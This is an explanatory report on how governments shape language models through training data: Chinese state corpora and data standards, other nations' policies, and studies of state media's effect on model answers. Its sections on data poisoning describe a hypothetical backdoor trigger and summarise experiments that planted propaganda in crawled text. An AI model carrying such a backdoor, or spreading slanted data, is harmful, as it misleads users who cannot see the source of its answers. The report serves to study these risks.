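# Government-Supplied Training Data: Political Slant and Poisoning in Language Models

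## How can a government shape an AI model through its training data?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on large language models, which are programs that produce text after learning the patterns in a very large collection of existing text, called a corpus. Most of the corpus comes from the public web, with smaller amounts from academic papers, books and computer code. Governments add to it whether they mean to or not, because they publish laws, statistics, speeches and school textbooks, and some control newspapers and broadcasters. Some also prepare text specifically for AI developers or set rules on what text developers may use.

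Some government-supplied training data serves a public purpose. Models do worse in languages that are rare in their training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts. A national archive may hold a lot of good text that never reached the web. But text contains judgments as well as facts, and a model trained on it can pick up both.

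### From web pages to a chatbot

To build training data, developers first collect web pages downloaded by programs called crawlers. Many start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such downloads. Most companies keep the next steps secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published all of them for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a starting collection of 252.6 billion web documents. The institute used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, pages of an unsuitable length, highly repetitive pages and non-English pages, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion.

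The team then decided how much each remaining page should count. A classifier, a small model that sorts documents, gave every page a quality score. Its examples of good text were mostly answers to questions and chatbot conversations, so "quality" meant likeness to those. One example of the recipe drops the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on a topic and includes the top 5% seven times. To balance topics, the researchers trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them, and calculated which mixture should score best. This sharply raised the share of science and software. None of these steps checked whether a page's account of a war, for example, was fair. The final mix held 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 76.1% came from web pages and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks.

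Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses this mix. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is near zero when that probability is high and grows as it falls. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to shrink the penalty, and repeats this across the whole corpus. The model learns grammar, facts and habits of argument through this one procedure, which does not check whether the text is true. If most documents about a war call it defensive, the model learns to give "defensive" a high probability when describing that war.

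Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Many developers then train it on more specialised text in a shorter stage called midtraining. Next, in post-training, developers train the model on sample answers, collect ratings of its replies, and reward the replies that score well. This stage shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. Its data is often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025). For the larger Olmo 3 model, post-training took about 9 days, compared with 47 days for all the earlier stages. Developers can also train an existing model on more raw text by the original method, which is called continued pretraining.

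The service that people use adds further layers without changing the model's parameters. Hidden instructions set the model's role, filters block certain questions or answers, and many chatbots use retrieval, which means they look up documents, often by web search, while they answer.

Suppose a ministry of education assembles a national history corpus of one billion tokens, about 7,500 books of ordinary length. It would make up less than 0.02% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, but 1% of the 100 billion tokens in its midtraining mix. Yet it might be most of the model's training text on the country's own wars and famines.

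### Four routes to the data

The ministry could supply its corpus directly to developers. It would need archives or writers, the rights to the material, and developers who want it. Developers probably will want it if the text is free, clean and legally safe. The developer knows exactly what it has taken, but everyone else depends on the developer to publish its sources.

A government can also certify corpora that other people have built. It needs legal power for this more than it needs text, since the state may demand that training data meet a standard or admit only approved models to its market. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a conference paper on how censors could use the methods of AI safety, adds that a large market extends this power abroad, because a company may find it cheaper to apply the strictest country's rules to all its users than to build a version for each country.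 Developers notice certification immediately, since they have to comply. Its effect on the text is harder to see because a certified corpus contains only the documents that passed.

A government that controls the press can shape a model without any contact with AI developers. It scripts or selects news, outlets of all kinds publish it, other websites copy it, and crawlers collect the copies. Censorship meanwhile keeps critical articles from appearing. Such control takes years to build, but governments that have it built it to influence their own citizens, so influencing models takes no extra work. Developers may easily miss this influence. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, matched documents in an open training dataset to news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or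 news domain, so a developer that blocked every such domain would have kept the other 88%. State media is also plentiful far beyond China. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) is a dataset of 118 million state media articles.

The last route is to plant text where foreign developers will collect it. Anyone who can publish online can try this, but they cannot choose which pages end up in a corpus, and most attempts fail. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated posting text in public comment sections and followed it through Olmo 3's filters. They estimated that about 0.13% of attempts would reach the corpus, though an attacker could make up for this by posting more. In their experiments with models far smaller than commercial ones, post-training on clean data removed more than 85% of the effect in the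 two largest. Languages with little text online may be easier to saturate. A site's moderators might notice a flood of odd posts, but the developer probably would not, because the usual filters evaluate each page as a whole and do not separate an article from the comments below it.

### Slant, value capture and data poisoning

Suppose the ministry's texts always describe a border war as defensive and cover a famine in only two lines. These texts could affect a model in three different ways.

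Suppose a ministry put school materials online ten years ago that described a war as defensive. Homework sites copied them, crawlers collected the copies, and a foreign chatbot now calls the war defensive when someone asks in the national language. The ministry meant to influence only pupils, but it also slanted the model. Training data can also be slanted without a government's involvement. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled six training datasets, mostly in English, and found between 1.7 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Across eight policy issues, the models' positions had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in their training data. Most base models already showed this pattern, and it persisted through post-training. A correlation over eight issues is what one would expect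 if the data caused the positions, but it cannot prove that it did.

State media can have the same kind of unplanned effect. Waight and colleagues compare its mechanism to data poisoning but add that it "does not necessarily require intent". In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for the political science site Good Authority, they write that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, but that they expect governments to try.

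Suppose instead that the ministry prepares the corpus for AI developers. Its staff leave out the memoirs of famine survivors, commission new essays on the war, and offer the result as a quality-assured national resource. A company trains a model on it, and the model's users never hear about the selection. If the model's judgments move towards the ministry's, that is value capture, which means a shift towards the judgments of whoever controls the training data without users being told. As with the school website, the slant is spread over many documents, each of which may be accurate on its own, but here someone who controls the data chose it to train a model. If the ministry and the company told users about the selection, the slant would remain, but it would no longer be value capture.

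Data poisoning means placing documents in training data to make the resulting model misbehave in a way the attacker wants. The ministry could itself be the victim if a rival state's agents slipped a small batch of documents into its archive before release, leaving the other texts unchanged. The resulting model would discuss the war normally until a question mentioned a certain treaty, and then it would cite a clause that does not exist. This behaviour is called a backdoor, and the signal that sets it off, here the treaty's name, is called the trigger. A small number of documents can be enough because the attacker wants one narrow behaviour rather than a general lean.

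Poisoning does not always involve a trigger, and without one it can be hard to distinguish from value capture. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, the planted texts favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. The aim was to change the model's judgment, but this counts as poisoning because the imagined attacker had no control over the corpus and no consent from the developer. A chatbot user could not tell whether the answer "the war was defensive" came from a school website, a ministry's selection or a foreign agent. Telling them apart takes evidence about how the text got into the corpus.

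### Changing the data or changing the model

A government that wants a model to avoid a subject or favour a view can press the developer to change post-training or add filters instead of altering the corpus. Ball and Hackemann compare these options, using filtering as their example of control through pretraining data. The last row of the table draws on their discussion.

| | Pretraining data | Post-training | Run-time control |
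|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pretraining pipeline | The model's parameters | The running service |
| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of making the change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |
| How to undo it | Teach the missing material later, or put it in the prompt | Train the change away, or get round it with adversarial prompts | Remove the instruction or filter |

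Computing cost is rated "very high" on the assumption that someone has to train a model from scratch to change its data. That is true of an existing model, but if a developer is about to train one anyway, changing the data takes little extra computing. The filtering system built for *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) to remove text related to biological weapons used less than 1% of the computing that training took. If a government works through the press or a donated corpus, the developer pays for the training.

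The same experiment supports the table on depth. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, while earlier safeguards that developers had added after pretraining failed within several hundred steps or fewer. *DETER* (2026), a later study of how to make models hard to retrain, cites further work from 2026 in which filtering held up. These results are about removing technical knowledge, so they do not establish that a political lean added to a corpus would last as long.

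The protection was also incomplete, because the filtered models could still use the missing facts when someone put them in the prompt. By the same logic, a model that had learned nothing about the famine could discuss a survivor's memoir if a user pasted it in, but the user would have to know the memoir existed.

Run-time control works quickly, but its effects tend to be noticeable. Ball and Hackemann describe how Elon Musk's chatbot Grok changed its tone soon after apparent changes to its hidden instructions. After an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", Grok gave antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, which the press reported widely. Refusals are just as easy to spot. A political slant from the training data gives users no such sign, because the model answers fluently and breaks no rule.

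### When does selection become misuse?

Every training corpus leaves something out. The Olmo 3 team discarded all web pages in languages other than English and gave science extra weight, and few people would call that censorship. Ceron and colleagues consider true political neutrality impossible for a model, since giving every opinion equal room would include defenses of Nazism. So a ministry is not at fault merely because it selected its texts.

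Ball and Hackemann propose what they consider a strict test for the misuse of control over a model. Control is misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression, freedom of thought and access to information, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor challenge it. They concede that many cases will stay disputed, because societies disagree on the limits of free speech and because whoever applies the test is influenced by their own background.

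The history corpus is one of the hard cases. If it gives a famine only two lines, the reason may be poor editorial judgment or an attempt to hide a crime, and readers cannot tell which from the text alone. If other books on the famine are freely available, it is unclear whether the corpus denies anyone access to information. The ministry will also say that it serves the nation and no private interest, so the second half of the test, read literally, may not apply to it. The part about users who cannot see or challenge the decision is easier to apply because it depends on what the ministry and the developer disclosed.

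This kind of disclosure is practical. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gives approximate token counts for each source in the model's pretraining data and lists sources that its developers considered but left out. A ministry could publish a similar list with the famine memoirs on it, but the list would not show which documents the ministry's staff had dropped from each source.

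## What training data do governments supply or certify?

In 2023, researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology tested ChatGPT with questions in Chinese. It described the basketball player Yao Ming as the first Chinese woman to play professionally in the United States and confused two classic novels written two centuries apart. The researchers also objected that it produced "biased commentary about China" and did not refuse political questions. In *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows* (The New York Times, August 2026), Pierson and Wang use the test to explain why Beijing wants to supply more of the world's training data.

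A government can supply more Chinese text to try to correct language models' factual errors, such as a wrong fact about Yao Ming, or to change political answers it doesn't like. Several of China's public datasets serve both purposes, so it can be hard to tell a public service from propaganda. China also regulates the data that companies gather for themselves, which few other governments do on political grounds.

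### Text that China offers to AI developers

Late in 2023, a committee tied to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced a corpus of 50 billion tokens in 100 million items. Developers can download it from the regulator's website after registering and proving their identity. The government approved the contents as consistent with its policies, according to The Decoder's *CCP releases politically approved LLM dataset with 50 billion tokens*. By comparison, Meta trained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens. The Decoder considers the corpus probably too small to train a capable model alone, but suitable as part of a larger mix or for aligning a model. The corpus is less than 1% of the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix but half the size of its midtraining mix.

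The People's Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee, offers what it calls a "mainstream values corpus", which supplies Chinese AI companies with training data that Party leaders consider permissible, according to the encyclopedia entry *People's Daily*. The entry doesn't give the size of the data or name any customers. The newspaper also sells a service called People's Proofreader, which checks other organisations' content. It agreed to supply its text for language research as well, and delivered the first batch in 1994, according to *People's Daily*, a catalogue entry from the Linguistic Data Consortium, an American data archive.

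The largest Chinese collection on the international sites GitHub and Hugging Face is WanJuan ("ten thousand scrolls"), which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory made and anyone can download. Pierson and Wang report that it covers history, sports, law, current events, medicine and literature, that the laboratory designed it to match "mainstream Chinese values", and that it also comes in Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese. According to the laboratory's 2023 paper, the first release contained more than 2 terabytes of text, images and video in Chinese and English, and the laboratory used WanJuan to train its own model, InternLM. This makes WanJuan a rare case of a political corpus with a known user.

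Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, has two large corpora: 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text and 1 terabyte in the languages of the Belt and Road, China's foreign infrastructure programme. The laboratory tells users that they can train models on the corpora inside its computing platform but cannot take the data away. The Chinese corpus is called PanGu, and its size matches the 1.1 terabytes that the laboratory and Huawei reported using for their PanGu-α model in 2021.

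Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *C-VARC*, present a much smaller resource, the Chinese Value Rule Corpus. Instead of articles, it contains 257,609 "rules of thumb" that turn abstract values into guidance for particular situations. They sort the rules under 12 core values in three groups, the same structure as the official list of "core socialist values", which runs from national prosperity to personal friendliness and includes democracy, the rule of law and patriotism. Two people independently reviewed 36,000 of the rules, about 14%, and a third settled disagreements.

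The researchers trained two small models on the corpus, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a test of Chinese moral judgment, Qwen scored 3 percentage points higher and Llama 13 points higher than versions trained only on the names of the values. The corpus can therefore change a foreign model as well as a Chinese one. But the team's separate comparison of models with Chinese annotators covered only non-political themes, so it does not show whether the rules carry a political line. C-VARC is a research project, and companies are not required to use it.

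Little is known about which commercial models use any of these corpora. Colville points out in *_China_Chatbot_15*, a 2025 China Media Project newsletter, that Alibaba and DeepSeek, like most AI companies, have not released their training data.

### The plan to 2028

These corpora are a small part of what the Chinese government is building. The National Data Administration, which runs the country's data policy, published a plan in 2026 to make China a data powerhouse by the end of 2028. Pierson and Wang report that the plan calls for high-quality datasets in more than two dozen fields, including scientific research, manufacturing and self-driving cars. Under the plan, government departments, companies and universities would share data that they now keep to themselves. The agency also wants specialists to label data, as mathematicians and lawyers do for American AI companies, and encourages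 universities to teach data labeling.

By September 2025 the agency's director was reporting more than 500 petabytes of high-quality datasets, according to *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a study by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. A petabyte is a thousand terabytes, and the internet regulator's 50 billion tokens would fill only about a fifth of one terabyte. Text could hardly account for such a total, so most of it must be images, video, measurements and business records. The Commission finds that the data drive targets industrial and operational records that nobody can collect from the web. The agency works with 26 ministries on the drive and promotes an "AI-Ready" standard with three conditions, none of them about politics. A dataset must be usable for training, need little preparation and measurably improve a model.

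Local and provincial governments had separately published 478,205 open datasets by 2025. In July 2026, the library of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and nearly 100 research institutes unveiled a national scientific corpus called Aocang. It covers all major disciplines and is meant to give AI systems reliable information for research, according to China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026). A developer in another country might gain a lot from such data at little political risk, at least in subjects like chemistry.

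The plan also calls for China to share datasets worldwide. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China pledged to share data with the dozens of developing countries attending, to help them build their own AI systems. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Pierson and Wang that this helps lock other countries into Chinese technology and aims "to make the world safer for the party".

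Some Chinese writers state the political purpose openly. Li (2024), in *建设新时代中国特色中文人工智能语料库的思考*, an article from the library of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that a model's political position depends mainly on its training corpus. Li wants the state to build a Chinese corpus as a national strategy to gain the initiative in international public opinion. Li says the corpus should have the correct political direction, be free and open, and be made for the whole world. WanJuan has all three features, although Li's proposal is one scholar's view and not government policy. The features also suit what the Communist Party calls information guidance, its policy of steering opinion by choosing what people are told as well as by withholding information.

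### How China certifies other people's data

A company that uses no state corpus must still meet state requirements for its training data. China's basic rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*), issued by the internet regulator and six other national bodies. They took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so universities and companies that develop models without offering them to the public there are exempt. Providers must uphold the core socialist values, and their services must not generate content that incites subversion, harms the national image or undermines national unity. When selecting training data, providers must also guard against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex and other characteristics.

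Chinese law requires providers to use data from legitimate sources and try to improve its "authenticity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity". Other countries' rules on AI contain similar words, but Colville argues that in Chinese law "objective" means whatever the Party considers objective. As a possible example, Colville cites DeepSeek's 2024 paper on its V2 model, whose developers filtered out "values influenced by regional cultures" to reduce bias. The only such culture they named was American. A company could use this kind of filtering to remove arguments for human rights, for example, and describe the result as more objective, but the paper does not prove that DeepSeek did so.

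Next comes filing, in which providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the regulator. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a guide for companies, explains that the duty began in 2022 with algorithms that recommend content and that regulators later extended it to synthetic media. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes filing as in practice a system of approval before release, which keeps politically unacceptable models from the public.

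Two national standards, published on 25 April 2025 and in effect since 1 November 2025, give companies measurable targets. GB/T 45654-2025 covers generative AI services as a whole and supports the filing process. Its drafters included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). GB/T 45652-2025 covers only training data, and the Standardization Administration of China has published the full text in Chinese as *生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025).

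The checks cover the data from collection to the finished model. The standards classify the material to be kept out as "illegal and unhealthy information".

| Stage | What the assessor checks | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | A random sample from each proposed source | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| After collection | A random sample from each source collected | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy |
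| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of the data, using keywords or classifiers | At least 98% acceptable |
| Finished model | Answers to 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |

"Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 kinds of content. Eight are violations of the core socialist values, including inciting subversion, harming the national image, undermining national unity, terrorism, pornography and "false and harmful information". Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individuals, such as defamation or loss of privacy. For the finished model, the standard adds inaccuracy and unhelpfulness in sensitive uses such as medicine, for a total of 31. A regulator in a democracy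 might well want to limit many of these, but a factual report of a massacre could count as harming the national image, and software can remove it in the same way that it removes pornography.

Between collection and the final checks, the provider must filter all the data using a list of at least 10,000 forbidden or suspicious keywords. The list must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political and social risks, and the provider must update it every week. This filtering is one reason the limit for a source is looser than the limits for the training data. A website can be 5% unacceptable when the provider first samples it, but the provider should remove most of the unacceptable content before training.

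Colville gives another reason for not setting the limit at zero, which is that varied sources make a model more capable. A model trained without any examples of an argument has no information about it. The final limits still allow some forbidden text, since up to 160 of the 4,000 hand-checked items can fail.

Suppose a foreign newspaper publishes 100 articles and six of them criticise Chinese policy in ways that count as illegal. The newspaper exceeds the 5% limit, so the provider cannot use any of its articles. But an open dataset can count as a single source. If the same 100 articles are part of a dataset with millions of harmless pages, the dataset passes, and the provider only has to filter out the six. Providers can therefore soften the rule considerably by choosing how to count their sources.

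The data standard has a similar difficulty because it requires several sources for each type of data, each supplying at least 1%. Taken literally, this would limit a provider to 100 sources of Chinese text, so no ordinary collection of web pages could comply if every site counted as a source. Providers presumably count a whole crawl or dataset as one source.

The standards also require providers to record where their data came from and what was done to it. Providers must store the page's address with each item of text from the web. For data from another organisation, they need the dataset's name, the supplier's name and a contract or licence. They may use a commercial supplier's data only if the supplier makes commitments about its source, quality and safety. If they train on what their users type, they need a record of the users' permission.

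Neither standard directs companies to train on the People's Daily or any other named corpus. The rules mostly exclude content rather than prescribe it. The closest they come to prescribing it is a requirement that providers who use foreign data, which includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data. This rules out a wholly foreign corpus but not a wholly domestic one.

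The rules for finished models are stricter about content than this suggests. A provider has to prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, image, history and heroic martyrs, so a company cannot pass by having its model refuse every question about China. The model has to answer these questions while avoiding all 31 risks.

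The data standard recommends that providers check for poisoned data, but a company that skips this check can still pass. The standard describes two kinds of poisoned data: data that makes a model worse in general, and data that causes wrong outputs for particular inputs. The broader standard requires regular inspection of the model for backdoors but sets no pass mark for it. Sampling a few thousand items may also miss a small number of planted documents, because the samples were designed to measure how common bad content is.

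The "T" in GB/T marks both standards as recommended, although a company that wants its service approved has good reason to follow them. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Some Chinese scholars would like looser rules for data. Lin (2025), in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, partly blames regulation for the shortage of good Chinese training data, and proposes regulating training data leniently and model output strictly. China would then keep its political limits on answers but rely less on controlling the corpus.

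### New rules for AI companions

Regulators have since moved some data requirements from recommended standards into binding rules. On 27 December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025) proposed rules for AI services that imitate a human personality, with comments open until 25 January 2026. The draft would have required providers to use datasets that conformed to the core socialist values and embodied "excellent traditional Chinese culture", according to a summary by GMT8 Press, *When providers carry out activities such as pre-training and optimization training* (2025). It would also have required them to prevent data poisoning and tampering, and to ensure that their sources were legal and traceable.

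Five government bodies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, Article 11 keeps the core socialist values and the duty to prevent poisoning and tampering, for pretraining as well as later training. It drops the phrase about traditional culture and the word "traceable", although providers must still make their training data more transparent. The final text is slightly less prescriptive because a corpus must avoid conflict with official values but no longer has to promote a particular culture.

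The measures cover only services that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual companions. They exclude ordinary question-answering, customer service, work assistants and educational tools. A covered provider must submit a safety assessment when it launches the service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must describe how the provider handled its training data. Provincial regulators review the assessments every year and can inspect the provider in person. Where no other law sets a penalty, they can fine it up to 100,000 yuan for serious violations, or up to 200,000 if someone's life or health was harmed. Those sums are trivial for a large AI company, but regulators can also order it to stop offering the service.

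### What other governments do

Many other governments supply training data, and most attach few conditions to what a model may then say. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology opened AIKosh in March 2025 as a national platform where developers can find datasets, models and tools. It grew out of a government programme that also pays for computing power. A related programme, Bhashini, collects text and speech in India's many languages. AIKosh does not regulate model outputs, but the government decides what to publish on it, so users could ask the same questions about selection as they would about a Chinese corpus.

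In the European Union's common data spaces, which the European Commission proposed in its 2020 data strategy, organisations share data under common rules but keep control over who uses it and how. The spaces cover fields such as health, agriculture and energy, as well as language resources. The Commission organises the exchange but does not compile a corpus of its own. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems, such as those that help to select job applicants, to examine their training data for biases that could cause discrimination or harm people's safety or rights. Like China's rules, this requirement applies to the data itself, but it does not list forbidden political content.

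Britain's planned National Data Library would give researchers and companies easier access to public-sector data. The government's January 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan recommended starting with at least five valuable public datasets. It also proposed a copyright-cleared collection of British media for AI training, perhaps with material from the National Archives, the British Library and the BBC, which Britain could license to other countries. These proposals also cover only data. But a collection of national media for export would partly resemble WanJuan, even though the BBC is far more independent of its government than the People's Daily is. The collection's compilers would have to decide, for example, which accounts of the British Empire to include.

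The US federal government holds vast amounts of data, much of it scientific. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to use federal scientific datasets to train AI models for research. Political decisions can still affect such data. In early 2025 American health agencies took down web pages and datasets to comply with a presidential order on gender, and a federal judge then ordered them to restore some of them. A crawler that visited during those weeks would have collected a different record of public health, although the agencies did not make the changes with AI in mind.

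American rules on political neutrality apply to what models produce. Ryan and colleagues note that an executive order of January 2025 called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". A second order that July, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that must not distort a model's answers. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing their hidden instructions, specifications or test results, without submitting their training data for approval.

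The American order covers only federal purchases, so a company can sell a different model to other customers or decline government work, while China's rules cover every service offered to the public in the mainland. Both governments speak of neutrality but decide for themselves which views count as bias. The American order regulates outputs, though a developer could respond by changing the training data.

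### Why public datasets are worth having

Public datasets can still be useful, because companies have little reason to collect text in a language with few paying customers. Colville, Yang and colleagues' *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study of Chinese AI abroad, quotes Singapore's digital minister as saying that models trained mainly on English "will perhaps not meet the requirements of Singapore" or its neighbours. A national library can help by turning its books and newspapers into usable text. The National Library of Norway has done this with the Norwegian Colossal Corpus, which also includes government reports and web pages.

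Even Chinese, with over a billion speakers, is somewhat short of good training data. *突破人工智能大模型的“数据瓶颈”* (Li, Feng and Huang, 2025) describes China's corpora as too few and too poor for the country's fast-growing AI industry, and proposes a national platform to run them. The meaning of Chinese words depends heavily on context, and early on, labelling Chinese data cost 1.8 to 2.5 times as much as labelling English data, according to the state-run news site Huanqiu. When many developers need the same expensive work, it makes sense for a government to pay for it once.

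Law gives governments another reason to supply data. Under the Chinese standard, a provider needs people's consent, or another legal basis, before it trains on their personal information, and it must not infringe copyright. A company that has crawled billions of pages can hardly check them all. A public body can clear the rights to a collection once and let every developer use it. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), a Norwegian study, found that models trained with copyrighted books and newspapers did better on Norwegian tests, although fiction may have made them worse. Results like these could help a government decide which rights are worth buying. In China, companies probably also find state corpora more attractive because an approved collection is likely to pass the checks described above.

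Public datasets can also be more accurate than the web. Huanqiu describes a medical knowledge collection released in Taizhou, in eastern China, in which medical experts check every entry and each fact has a named source. The site defines high-quality data in general as text that has passed fact-checking and professional review. That standard works well for drug doses, but for the history of a famine, its reliability depends heavily on who the reviewers are and whether they are free to disagree with the government.

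Better language coverage can also serve purposes the speakers would not choose. Ryan and colleagues found that the Chinese government is backing models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean because companies see too little profit in them. This is the usual economic case for public support, but the stated aim is to monitor and control what people write and say in those languages.

*人工智能就绪的公共语料库* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, sets out what a good public corpus needs. Developers should be able to find, access, use, train on and trust it. It should also be open, benefit people fairly, accept contributions from others and be legitimate. Some of China's own corpora would do poorly on openness. Outsiders cannot take away a copy of Peng Cheng Laboratory's text to study, for example, though they can download and read WanJuan.

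## What does state media already in web data do to model answers?

China's official corpora are recent, but its state news has been on the web for decades, and developers everywhere have collected it with other web data. In Nature in May 2026, Waight and colleagues published the most thorough attempt so far to measure how this news affects models' answers. They ran six studies because no single test could trace its influence from a propaganda office to a chatbot's answer. They looked for state news in training data, trained a model on it, compared chatbots' answers in Chinese and English, and repeated that comparison for 37 other countries.

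### Finding state news in training data

The team started with two collections of state-coordinated media, which is news that a government scripts or selects, whichever outlet publishes it. One held 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from China's central authorities. Many of these had run in commercial papers. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news.

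They compared these articles with CulturaX, a public training dataset that contains 189 million documents in Chinese. For each document, a program counted every run of five consecutive words. It then scored pairs of documents by the cosine similarity of their counts, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The numerator grows with each run that the two documents share, and the denominator corrects for length. If the documents are equally long and neither repeats a run, they score 0.2 when they share a fifth of their runs. The team counted any score of at least 0.2 as a match. To check this threshold, two research assistants read a sample of pairs and judged whether one text was copied from the other or both were copied from a third. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged 86% to involve copying and the other 95%.

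By this measure, 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly that rate. Documents that named political leaders or institutions matched more often, at 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. The rate was highest for meetings of the Party's Central Committee. The team also ran Chinese Wikipedia, a collection of similar size, through the same procedure and found a twelfth as many matches.

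Few of the matching pages were on known government or news sites, and the ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company's and a machinery maker's. Typically, a page shared some passages with a state article rather than reprinting it, because the page combined several items or used the same official phrases. The 1.64% therefore measures the spread of the state's language as well as copies of its articles.

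OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested what the companies' models had memorised. A model can often complete a phrase that appeared many times in its training data. The researchers picked the 1,000 phrases of 20 words most typical of state-coordinated media, and the 1,000 most typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave the first ten words of each to five models from 2024 or earlier, and counted a phrase as memorised if the model's ending was close to the real one. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the phrases from other pages.

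Official Chinese is full of set phrases, which models might complete correctly by guessing. To test this, the team searched 9.5 million documents for other endings to each phrase. They found only one ending for 44% of the ordinary phrases, many of which were standard disclaimers, but for just 6% of the state phrases, so the state phrases were harder to guess. The models had very likely trained on this language, although memory tests cannot show how much of it was in their training data or whether it changed their answers.

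### Training a model on state news

To test whether such text can change answers, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining three copies of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model that anyone can download and modify. They chose it because its training data contained very little Chinese. The first copy was trained on scripted news. The second was trained on unscripted articles from China's state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. The third was trained on general Chinese web pages, from which the team had removed anything that resembled state-coordinated media. To save computing, they trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged. They then used the same 6,706 examples, nearly all in English, to train each copy to answer questions.

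The researchers asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer of a copy without the extra Chinese text. After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, a copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text also raised the rate, but by less.

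After 64,000 training examples, the team asked the copies whether China is an autocracy. The original model said it is, as did the copy trained on web pages. The copy trained on unscripted news said it is not and described a "hybrid" system, while the copy trained on scripted news called China "a democratic country". Both news copies were trained on Chinese articles from a controlled press on similar subjects, so the difference between them is the best evidence that scripted news has an effect of its own. The two sets of articles were only loosely matched, though, because the topic categories were as broad as "business and finance".

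The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong), then Japanese, then Korean. These languages share some tokens with the simplified Chinese used on the mainland. English answers also shifted, but less.

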